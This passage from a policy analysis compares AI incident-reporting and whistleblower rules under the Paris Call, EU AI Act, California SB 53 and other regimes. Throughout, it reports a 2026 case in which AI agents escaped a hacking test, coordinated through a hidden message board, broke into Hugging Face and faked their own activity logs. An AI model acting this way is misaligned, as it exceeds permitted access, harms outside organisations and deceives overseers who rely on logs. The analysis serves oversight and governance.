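The Call would have made the clearest difference in late May, when a team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board. Nothing on the Act's list had happened yet, so OpenAI had no serious incident to report. Under the Code, it should at most have recorded a near miss and checked whether its risk assessment still held. But the observation fits the declaration's phrase "material precursor signals of serious harm". A developer that took the promise seriously would have told somebody outside the company, six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

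The Paris Call's other substantive addition is cross-border sharing. Reports under Article 55 go to the AI Office in Brussels, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have no right to see them. The Act also does not require developers to warn each other, even when a flaw in one company's test environment probably exists in everyone else's.

The Act already binds the most important company signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic offer models with systemic risk in the EU, and Mistral AI and Microsoft probably do. Hugging Face, Synthesia and Black Forest Labs are less likely to have trained a model above the threshold. Google and Meta did not sign the Call, but they have the same duties for any such model they offer in the EU, so the Act is a better source of information about them than the Paris arrangement. Among the governments, Finland, France and the Netherlands apply the Act as EU members.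 Norway adopts such laws through its agreement with the EU, on a separate timetable.

OpenAI and Anthropic could most easily keep the promise they made in Paris by sending the other governments that signed a copy of each report for the AI Office. The confidentiality rules in Article 78 restrict what the authorities may pass on, but they don't stop a company from sharing its own account. Canada, Japan and the UK could then use the Code's five-day deadline too, without holding another summit to agree on one.

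## Incident reporting in US state law and in other countries

No American government signed the Paris Call, but three US states have passed laws that require AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena, who tested the definition of "critical safety incident" on the Hugging Face breach for the Institute for Law and AI, point out that it is identical in all three laws, so any flaw in California's definition is also in the other two.

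### What California requires

Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer and must report incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it. The computing threshold is a weak point, because a model trained with less computing power can still be very capable, and the law only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

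There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

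A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

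Three of the four categories therefore require actual harm. If a model's weights are stolen, its developer has nothing to report under the first category until somebody is hurt, whereas the EU's Code of Practice gives a company five days to report the same theft. A loss of control, however long it lasts, falls outside the third category if it injures nobody.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, within fifteen days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which can be the police instead of Cal OES. The report gives the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The developer may amend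 the report later.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the secure portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This is unusual and could be valuable, since outsiders found the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. But the agency must review only developers' reports, and "may" review those from the public.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the state's attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security, according to the text of the reporting section on Counsel Stack, a legal database. The public gets an anonymised yearly summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the State of California's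 register of official reports.

The maximum fine for violating a safety framework is $1 million per violation, according to the news organisation CalMatters (2025). The same maximum applies to a failure to report, according to Monitordaily's *Who's Monitoring the Monster?*, but only for large frontier developers. Smaller ones must also report but do not face this penalty. Even for large developers, the sum is modest compared with fines under the EU's AI Act, which can reach €300 million for a company with €10 billion in annual turnover.

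### New York and Illinois

California gives developers fifteen days to report an incident. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, as Fischer and Presta note. A developer with an incident in 2027 will therefore have three days to settle its account of what happened, and California's longer deadline will matter much less.

The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). New York's Department of Financial Services, an experienced regulator, oversees the law. Illinois, unlike the other two states, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). An auditor with access to a company's logs might find an incident that the company had missed or had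 decided not to report.

### Testing the definition on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena asked whether SB 53 and its two successors would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the three categories that require harm. The remaining category covers deception, and an incident must satisfy all three of its elements.

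*Deception of the developer.* Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might satisfy this element, because the agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. But deception is hard to define, especially if it depends on what an AI agent intends, and the agents could also be said to have simply used every available means of solving the task. At the time, it was not public whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. A month later, the METR and Redwood review found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. This element now looks satisfied, because a developer relies on those logs to monitor its agents.

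California's AI law makes an exception for evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that this expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack in a closed environment. As far as anyone knows, it was not testing whether they would deceive it or attack a real company. On KQED's reading, a developer could avoid reporting almost anything by testing the model for something else at the time.

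Arnold and Llerena consider *materially increased catastrophic risk* the hardest element to satisfy. The breach caused little financial loss and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or enormous damage in the definition. Autonomous hacking skill does make the possible consequences of a model's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI.

There is a reasonable argument that the breach was reportable. It involved two kinds of conduct named in the definition of catastrophic risk, a cyberattack without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control. The model also only has to demonstrate the increased risk, so the small amount of damage isn't decisive. Several hundred agents that can coordinate a break-in at a technology company could presumably attack a hospital network. But this argument would make nearly any impressive unsupervised hack reportable if the model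 also deceived somebody. It seems doubtful that the legislature meant to go that far, so an official had good grounds for deciding that the breach wasn't reportable.

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a California legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. METR and Redwood published their review sixteen days later, so the evidence about the faked logs was not yet public. An agency spokesperson told the news site that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is true, but the deception category does not depend on whether an event is a cybersecurity incident, and the agency has not explained which of the three elements it thought was missing.

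Even a report would have given the state little information. Arnold and Llerena list questions that the short form does not cover, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. An answer to the last question would have revealed the message board that an OpenAI team had observed in May. Arnold and Llerena want state agencies to have the power to write more detailed rules and to investigate.

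In the transcript of the same hearing, which CalMatters published as *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru testifies that the company reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs after hearing about OpenAI's breach. It found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. California's legislators learned this from a witness they had invited to talk about cybersecurity, at a meeting they had scheduled before the news broke. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was "actually complying with SB 53".

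Other parts of SB 53 may be more useful than the reporting duty. Large developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. Their published frameworks must cover the risk that a model circumvents oversight during internal use, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who has announced an investigation into the breach, could examine whether OpenAI followed its framework between May and July without having to prove that the company owed the state a report.

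### Plans to strengthen the law

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener may be too confident, because although SB 1047 listed more kinds of event, including a model acting autonomously in ways that no user had requested, the event still had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm. The state and the company would have argued over that word much as they could over the last element of SB 53. The annual audits and shutdown mechanism that SB 1047 required would probably have made more difference.

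*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company called on the state in August to strengthen SB 53. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, which revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, however, because only the legislature can do that.

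In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to carry out SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a first step. They argue that companies know the technology best and should design their own safeguards, while the state collects evidence and checks the companies' claims. They also write that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. This understates a serious problem, because the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks but generated none about the most important incident of its first year.

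### The federal government

Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts. Some federal rules require the organisation that suffers a break-in to report it, as the EU's NIS2 directive does. Under a 2022 law, for example, operators of critical infrastructure will have to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours once the government's cybersecurity agency has issued the final rules.

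The administration has responded to the summer's incidents mainly through an agreement with the industry. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* mentions four layers of oversight, with both internal and external audits.

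Reporting incidents to the government does not appear to be one of these layers. An external auditor might well find an incident, but auditors normally report to the company that hired them, and its board has its own reasons to keep the incident private. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force. If it does, the details of the audits will matter a great deal, because an auditor required to inform the government would in effect be a channel for incident reports.

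Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the accord, so they have promised the White House that they will supervise themselves but have not joined the Paris signatories in promising to share incident information with outsiders.

Congress has considered incident reporting several times, mostly as a voluntary measure. Wei and Heim cite two bills from 2024 that would have set up or explored voluntary reporting systems at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. White House memoranda from 2024 did require government contractors to report "serious AI incidents" to federal agencies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of advanced systems take part in a government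 testing programme. The programme could uncover dangerous behaviour, but it is meant to test models before release. A separate rule would have to specify whom a developer must notify if its agent escaped between tests.

In California, Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the designated rules then counts as complying with SB 53. Companies would like this because they would file one report instead of several. Arnold and Llerena give a better reason for federal involvement. States often lack the expertise and authority to deal with threats to national security. They add that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use, so a worrying finding could stay inside a state agency that can do little about it.

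### Australia and China

Australia has moved furthest since the summer. On 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review the government commissioned after the Medicare breach. The third is to consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by AI agents, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Accepting it does not require anyone to report incidents, and the review sets no start date.

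The trigger, "misaligned behaviour", describes what the model does, so it does not require a death, a billion dollars in damage or even a victim. A law with this trigger would have covered the German wiki as well as the Medicare portal, but it would raise the same problem of volume as near-miss reporting. The review also asks agencies to examine penalties for egregious breaches of regulation.

China has had a reporting rule for generative AI since August 2023, but it is mainly a tool for controlling what chatbots tell the public. Companies that offer generative AI services must give users a way to report problems and must themselves report "illegal content" to the authorities, as Wei and Heim describe. The rule exempts research and development that has not led to a public service in China, so it would not cover an agent that escaped from a Chinese laboratory during training.

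China's general cybersecurity rules are more relevant to a break-in, and they set very short deadlines. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour to report a serious incident, and most other network operators have had four. But under these rules too, reports come mainly from the organisation whose network was affected, and Beijing would learn of an escaped agent only after the agent had done considerable damage.

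### Britain, Canada and Japan

According to Wei and Heim, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. No Paris signatory outside the EU had one, and Britain, Canada and Japan still appear to rely on general laws and voluntary promises.

Britain has the strongest technical institution of the three but no AI reporting law. Developers work with the AI Security Institute voluntarily. Regulations from 2018 give operators of essential services and certain digital companies 72 hours to notify their regulator of a serious disruption. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, adds an initial notice within 24 hours and extends the rules to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT. Neither measure requires a developer to report that its agent has broken into somebody else's system,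 so British law would not require the rapid reporting that the government might want other G20 members to promise in its "Manchester Compact".

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act included a reporting duty, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. A voluntary code from 2023 remains. Companies that sign it promise to keep records of incidents, which can help a later investigator but don't alert anyone. Canadian privacy law requires companies to report data breaches that create a real risk of significant harm, but this duty again falls on whoever held the data.

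Japan passed a deliberately light AI law in May 2025. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and can give companies guidance. Companies are supposed to cooperate, but there are no fines if they refuse. For incident reporting, Japan relies on the Hiroshima code of conduct. In the version from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, developers should "work towards" reporting incidents.

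### The regimes compared

| Regime | Trigger | Addressee | Deadline | Unreleased models | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Serious incidents | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | No undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Disputed | Not required | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| California | Critical safety incidents | Cal OES; another authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Covered above 10^26 operations | Yearly anonymised summary | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
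| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Critical safety incidents | State authorities | 72 hours | Within the shared definition of an incident | No individual reports expected | New York: up to $1 million for a first violation |
| US federal level | No general duty | None | None | No rule | None | None |
| Australia | Under consideration: misaligned behaviour, cyber incidents involving agents | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
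| China | Illegal content; serious cybersecurity incidents | Chinese authorities | 1 to 4 hours for most serious cyber incidents | Exempt from the generative AI rule | Not required | Under general cybersecurity law |
| Britain, Canada, Japan | No AI-specific duty | Cyber and data regulators, for victims' reports | Varies; 72 hours for essential services in Britain | No rule | Varies | None specific to AI |
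| Paris Call | Serious cyber and AI control incidents; precursor signals | Governments and AI companies | "Timely" | No exemption | No promise on incidents | None |

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by how much computing went into its training, so it covers models the company hasn't released, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use. The EU requires reports of more kinds of incident than California does, at least if the Commission is right about cybersecurity breaches, but its rules may not apply until a model is on the market. An escape by an unreleased model that harms nobody can therefore fall outside both sets of rules.

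The Paris Call would fill that gap if the signatories carried it out. Serious control incidents and precursor signals can occur without an injury or a released model, and in the text on Government.nl, the developers' promise to be able to shut models down mentions "training and internal use". OpenAI and Anthropic would then tell governments about the kind of event that Cal OES decided it did not need to know about.

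Britain, Canada and Japan would gain the most from a developer's promise to report incidents to them directly. They have no reporting law of their own for these events, and the American states are unlikely to help them. California's list of bodies that may receive a report includes the federal government and the governor but no foreign government, so a report filed there has no obvious way to reach these countries. Under such a promise, the developer would also warn other AI companies, which none of the laws in the table requires.

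The signatories' promises would do little to establish deadlines or penalties, and they would not cover incidents at Google, Meta or xAI. The public would also learn little about incidents, because the promise to publish findings covers only evaluations. California's first annual summary of incident reports, due in January, will give the signatories an example they could easily copy, if any company has sent Cal OES a report.

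## Channels for whistleblowers

The EU and California require companies to report certain incidents, but these rules work only if the company notices an incident and decides that it must be reported. Employees may know about events that their employer has misjudged or kept to itself. To learn about those events, a government needs a way for individuals to report them.

A company's own account of an incident can leave out warnings from its employees, as OpenAI's correspondence with Congress shows. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats described this exchange in a letter of 29 October, citing The New York Times, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity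 incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, who led the letter, had asked OpenAI about the breach in August, and the company's reply did not mention the warnings. It referred him to a conference talk, a blog post and the review by METR and Redwood Research, among other things, according to a follow-up letter from the Office of Congressman Greg Casar. Casar also wrote to Anthropic, and complained that both companies were unwilling to give Congress the information it had requested, according to a press release from his office.

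Soon after 16 companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, current and former employees of AI labs also warned that their employers could not be relied on to share information about risks voluntarily and called for better protection for whistleblowers, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*.

### What the clause promises

In the text on Government.nl, policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" to whistleblowers, who should be able to raise concerns "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". A government could put a secure web form online within weeks. Removing the fear of retaliation is harder because it requires a law that penalises employers who retaliate. The signatories do not expressly promise such a law, but a government without one would need to do more than provide a web form, because a channel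 that people could lose their jobs for using would not fit the text's description.

The concerns must be about "systemic risks", which the signatories do not define. Under the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk is roughly one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and could cause significant harm on a large scale. An employee's concern that a model could help somebody build a biological weapon would easily qualify. It is less clear whether the clause protects an employee who reports that an agent has broken into one government portal and that the company has told nobody. The employee could argue that the break-in reveals a wider risk, but shouldn't have to win that argument to be safe from dismissal. The signatories put this clause directly after the one on sharing information about serious incidents, and could easily have extended it to incidents that a company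 fails to report.

"Reasonable grounds" is a more familiar condition. Under the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, it means that the person had good reason to believe the information was true when reporting it. This protects people who make honest mistakes but not those who invent accusations. The Paris wording could also mean that the whistleblower needs good reason to think the risk itself is real. That would be a much worse test, because experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and an employer could nearly always find one to call the concern unreasonable. Governments should therefore adopt the EU meaning.

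The clause covers "employees and other relevant stakeholders" but doesn't say who decides which stakeholders are relevant. Contractors presumably are, since they often do the same work as employees. Outside evaluators should be too, because they may see a company's logs and internal messages. Former staff are the most important group to name. They can speak more freely than people who still need the salary, but a company can sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so the reference to "legal" retaliation matters. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers told the US securities regulator that the company had illegally imposed restrictive severance and nondisclosure terms, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

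Developers promise less than governments do. They "recognize the importance" of internal governance with "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers". This wording may not cover a security engineer who finds a strange message board in the logs, and it does not cover outside evaluators. Developers also say they are committed to "working on" a governance structure with independent oversight, which might eventually give staff someone to approach outside their chain of command.

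### Existing protection in the EU and the United States

The EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act added breaches of the Act itself from 2 August 2026. Before that date, a whistleblower at an AI company had to connect the concern with a field already on the list, such as product safety or data protection. An employee who reported OpenAI's message board in late May would therefore have had a weaker legal position than one who reported it in August.

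| | Who may report | What about | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call | Employees and "other relevant stakeholders" | Systemic risks | Signatory governments |
| EU directive with Article 87 | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Employer, national authorities, EU bodies; the public under certain conditions |
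| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with authority to act |
| US federal bill | Current and former employees, contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI; serious dangers to the public; security lapses | Federal authorities, Congress, employer |

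The directive's most useful rule is that a company that dismisses somebody who has made a protected report has to prove that it had other, justified reasons. Its main weakness for AI is that it covers breaches, and an alarming event may not be one. For example, lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models in testing. But the directive also protects whistleblowers who reasonably but wrongly believed that their information fell within its scope.

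In 2025, the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter called the existing whistleblower protections limited and asked the AI Office to set up its own channel. Their statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, asked for anonymous communication and the same rights whistleblowers have when they report to a national authority, including deadlines for a response. The AI Office opened an online tool that November. People with a professional connection to a model provider can use it to report suspected breaches anonymously and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. It is the existing channel closest to what the Paris signatories describe, but it belongs to the European Commission, which did not sign.

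SB 53 protects fewer people, because it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes contractors and most of a company's engineers. Its list of protected recipients omits Cal OES, the agency that receives companies' incident reports, although California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of law to any government agency. But SB 53 is stricter than the Paris Call on internal channels. Large developers must let the covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month on what it is doing about the report. OpenAI and Anthropic had been under that duty for ten months when they recognized the importance of reporting lines in Paris.

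No general federal law in the US protects people who report dangers from AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, who pressed OpenAI about its nondisclosure terms in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would protect people, including former employees and contractors, who report a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. This is close to what the Paris clause calls for from governments. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill.

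### Which signatories already have a channel

France and the Netherlands come closest among the nine governments on the Dutch list. Both go further than the directive requires by protecting reports of certain threats to the public interest as well as breaches of EU law. Whistleblowers can turn to the Defender of Rights in France and the House for Whistleblowers in the Netherlands. Finland has a central channel at the Office of the Chancellor of Justice, but its law is more limited to listed fields. None of the three countries has a channel built for AI, and their existing channels would probably have to pass a report about a frontier model to the AI Office.

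Norway and Britain protect workers who report dangers to health or safety, a category that is a reasonable substitute for "systemic risks". In Britain, workers who report outside their company are best protected if they go to a body on an official list, and the AI Security Institute does not appear to be on it. Adding the institute would be a quick way for the British government to keep its promise.

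Japan's whistleblower law covers offences under listed statutes, so it is little help with AI concerns, because the country's AI law has no penalties. Canada has a disclosure system for federal public servants, and its criminal code forbids employers to punish staff who tell the police about an offence, but it has no general channel for private-sector workers with a safety concern. Bahrain and Sierra Leone don't seem to have any comparable law or channel. So five or six of the nine have laws or channels they could extend, but none yet offers AI researchers a channel that plainly covers everything in the clause.

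### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its review of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation. Wang was a programme manager.

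OpenAI wrote on 9 October that "a thorough investigation" had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (according to ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR.

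Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert over the messaging app Signal. Constantin reports that the company checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research and a co-author of the review with METR.

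The researchers tell a different story in Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They write that they never believed they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required, and that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. Their individual accounts differ considerably:

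- Korbak was told in a meeting, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote on X.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He discussed this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
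- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) reports that the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them. That would give OpenAI a possible motive to retaliate, but it doesn't show that the company did. A developer also has legitimate reasons to stop even well-meaning employees from sending its model designs to outsiders.

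The dismissals came more than a month before the Paris Call, so the clause could not have applied to them. Had it been in force, protection would have depended on whom the researchers told. The clause promises channels for reporting to governments, but METR is a non-profit and Greenblatt worked for a private laboratory. Korbak and colleagues do not describe a report to any government, so on the public facts the clause would have protected none of them, even if everything in their letter is true. OpenAI is also an American company, and the United States did not sign the Call.

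Suppose Korbak had taken his concerns to Britain's AI Security Institute instead. The recipient would belong to a signatory government. The subject would probably qualify as a systemic risk, since he had studied why OpenAI's newest models were becoming harder to monitor, and developers rely on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour. His work would also give him reasonable grounds. The case would depend on three things that only OpenAI's records and the messages could establish.

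The reason for the dismissal matters. If OpenAI would have dismissed anyone who discussed model designs with an outsider in disappearing messages, his report to the institute was not the cause, but if colleagues had done the same and kept their jobs, the policy looks like a pretext. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say they were still changing. A dated copy of the policy would do much to settle what the rules were at the time. It also matters how much he disclosed. The EU directive protects people who reasonably believe that what they reveal is necessary to expose a breach, so a description of the monitoring problem would be easier to defend than a full model design. If the messages have disappeared, neither side may be able to prove what was in them.

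Wang's case is different because, by her own account, opening the email had nothing to do with raising a concern. The clause could help her only if OpenAI used the email as an excuse to punish her for something else, such as her safety work. She suggested as much when she wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

A government channel that keeps a whistleblower's name from the employer does little good if the employer can find the conversation by checking the whistleblower's phone. A secure channel should leave no trace on the phone, but people who use it will tend to do things, such as deleting messages, that look suspicious in a company investigation.

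Governments could keep their promise in full and still leave staff who talk to evaluators unprotected. The independent evaluation that the signatories want works badly if staff are afraid to talk. No company can let each employee decide which secrets to disclose, so the terms have to be clear beforehand. A written agreement for each evaluation could list what staff may discuss and whom to ask when in doubt, and allow the evaluator to take unresolved concerns to a government. Korbak and colleagues similarly ask OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The House Democrats went further and asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. As Constantin describes it, their request is not limited to information shared with governments.

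## How the declaration divides duties between developers and governments

The second commitment of the Paris Call is about "responsibility and accountability", but a full account of each party's obligations also needs a third term, liability. Responsibility is a duty to act, accountability means having to answer for how one acted, and liability means having to compensate for harm. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* distinguishes the same three terms but uses "responsibility" more loosely, for a causal link between an actor and an outcome. It also warns that the terms' meanings vary between languages. In French, for example, *responsabilité* covers most of these meanings.

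Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to schedule operations. A software company agreed to test every update but skipped a test, and a patient's operation came too late. The company is responsible because testing was its job. The hospital's director is accountable to the health ministry and has to explain why nobody noticed. The regional government that owns the hospital is liable if a court orders it to compensate the patient.

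Accountability only works if there is somebody to answer to. The Paris signatories affirm that everyone is accountable but don't say to whom. They mention oversight by national authorities only in connection with safety standards. This vagueness probably made agreement easier, since a government can take accountability to mean answering to a regulator while a company takes it to mean publishing a report.

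### Who promises what

The table breaks down the second commitment as it appears in the text on Government.nl.

| Actor | Verb | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | "affirm" | The principle that all actors are responsible and accountable according to their role |
| All signatories | "commit to ensure" | Strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation |
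| Policy makers | "recognize the need" | Legal frameworks that clarify responsibility and accountability for large-scale damage |
| Developers | "commit to disclose" | Models' capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Developers | "commit to" support | Evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, where appropriate |
| Developers | "commit to implement" | Means of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use |
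| Developers | "acknowledge" | The risk from removed or circumvented safeguards, and the importance of addressing it |
| Developers | "recognize the importance" | Internal governance that requires risk management, monitoring, red-teaming and protected reporting lines |
| Developers | "are committed to working on" | A governance structure with defined responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight |

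"Commit" is the strongest of these verbs. In a non-binding text it creates only a political promise, but outsiders can check whether the signatory has kept it. "Committed to working on" is much weaker, because a developer keeps that promise as long as anyone at the company is doing some work on the issue.

A signatory that "recognizes" or "acknowledges" something accepts that it is true or important but promises nothing further. The wording could still matter in court, because negligence in many countries depends partly on whether a company could have foreseen the harm. A developer that has signed a statement about the risk of removed safeguards will find it hard to argue that it never thought of that risk.

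Developers make three firm promises in this commitment, and governments make none. In a post summarizing the meeting, which Stanciuc reproduces, Macron likewise applies the priority about taking responsibility only to model developers. Heads of government can't promise laws that their parliaments may reject, which is a reasonable excuse, but they could have promised to propose such laws.

Developers and governments share the promise on safety standards, but developers have to comply with the standards, while governments have to set or recognise them and then supervise. Because the declaration says "recognized", a government can adopt standards written by someone else. For example, Canada could recognise the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and Cohere would then have promised strict compliance with it in Canada too.

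Qualifiers considerably weaken some of the developers' promises, and the promise to support independent evaluation has the most. Developers will give this support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The declaration names nobody to judge what is appropriate, so each developer will presumably judge for itself. The reference to existing practices also lets a company that gives evaluators little access today continue to do so. This is hard to reconcile with the shared promise a few lines earlier, which calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" without those qualifiers. In a dispute, a developer would rely on the narrower sentence because it deals specifically with developers.

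The disclosure promise has only one qualifier, the word "known". A company that tests little knows of few risks and has little to disclose.

The shutdown promise covers only models within the developer's control, which excludes copies that others have downloaded or stolen. The examples in brackets, "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", also leave room for a developer to argue that being able to restrict a model is enough. But the promise is stronger than most because it mentions training and internal use. All the break-ins of 2026 came from models in training, testing or similar internal work, where a company might otherwise have seen no need for an off switch.

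### "Based on their role in this ecosystem"

The signatories took the idea of role-based responsibility from earlier texts but kept only role as a criterion. Under the OECD principle, accountability also depends on the context and must be "consistent with the state of the art". For managing risks, the OECD adds actors' "ability to act".

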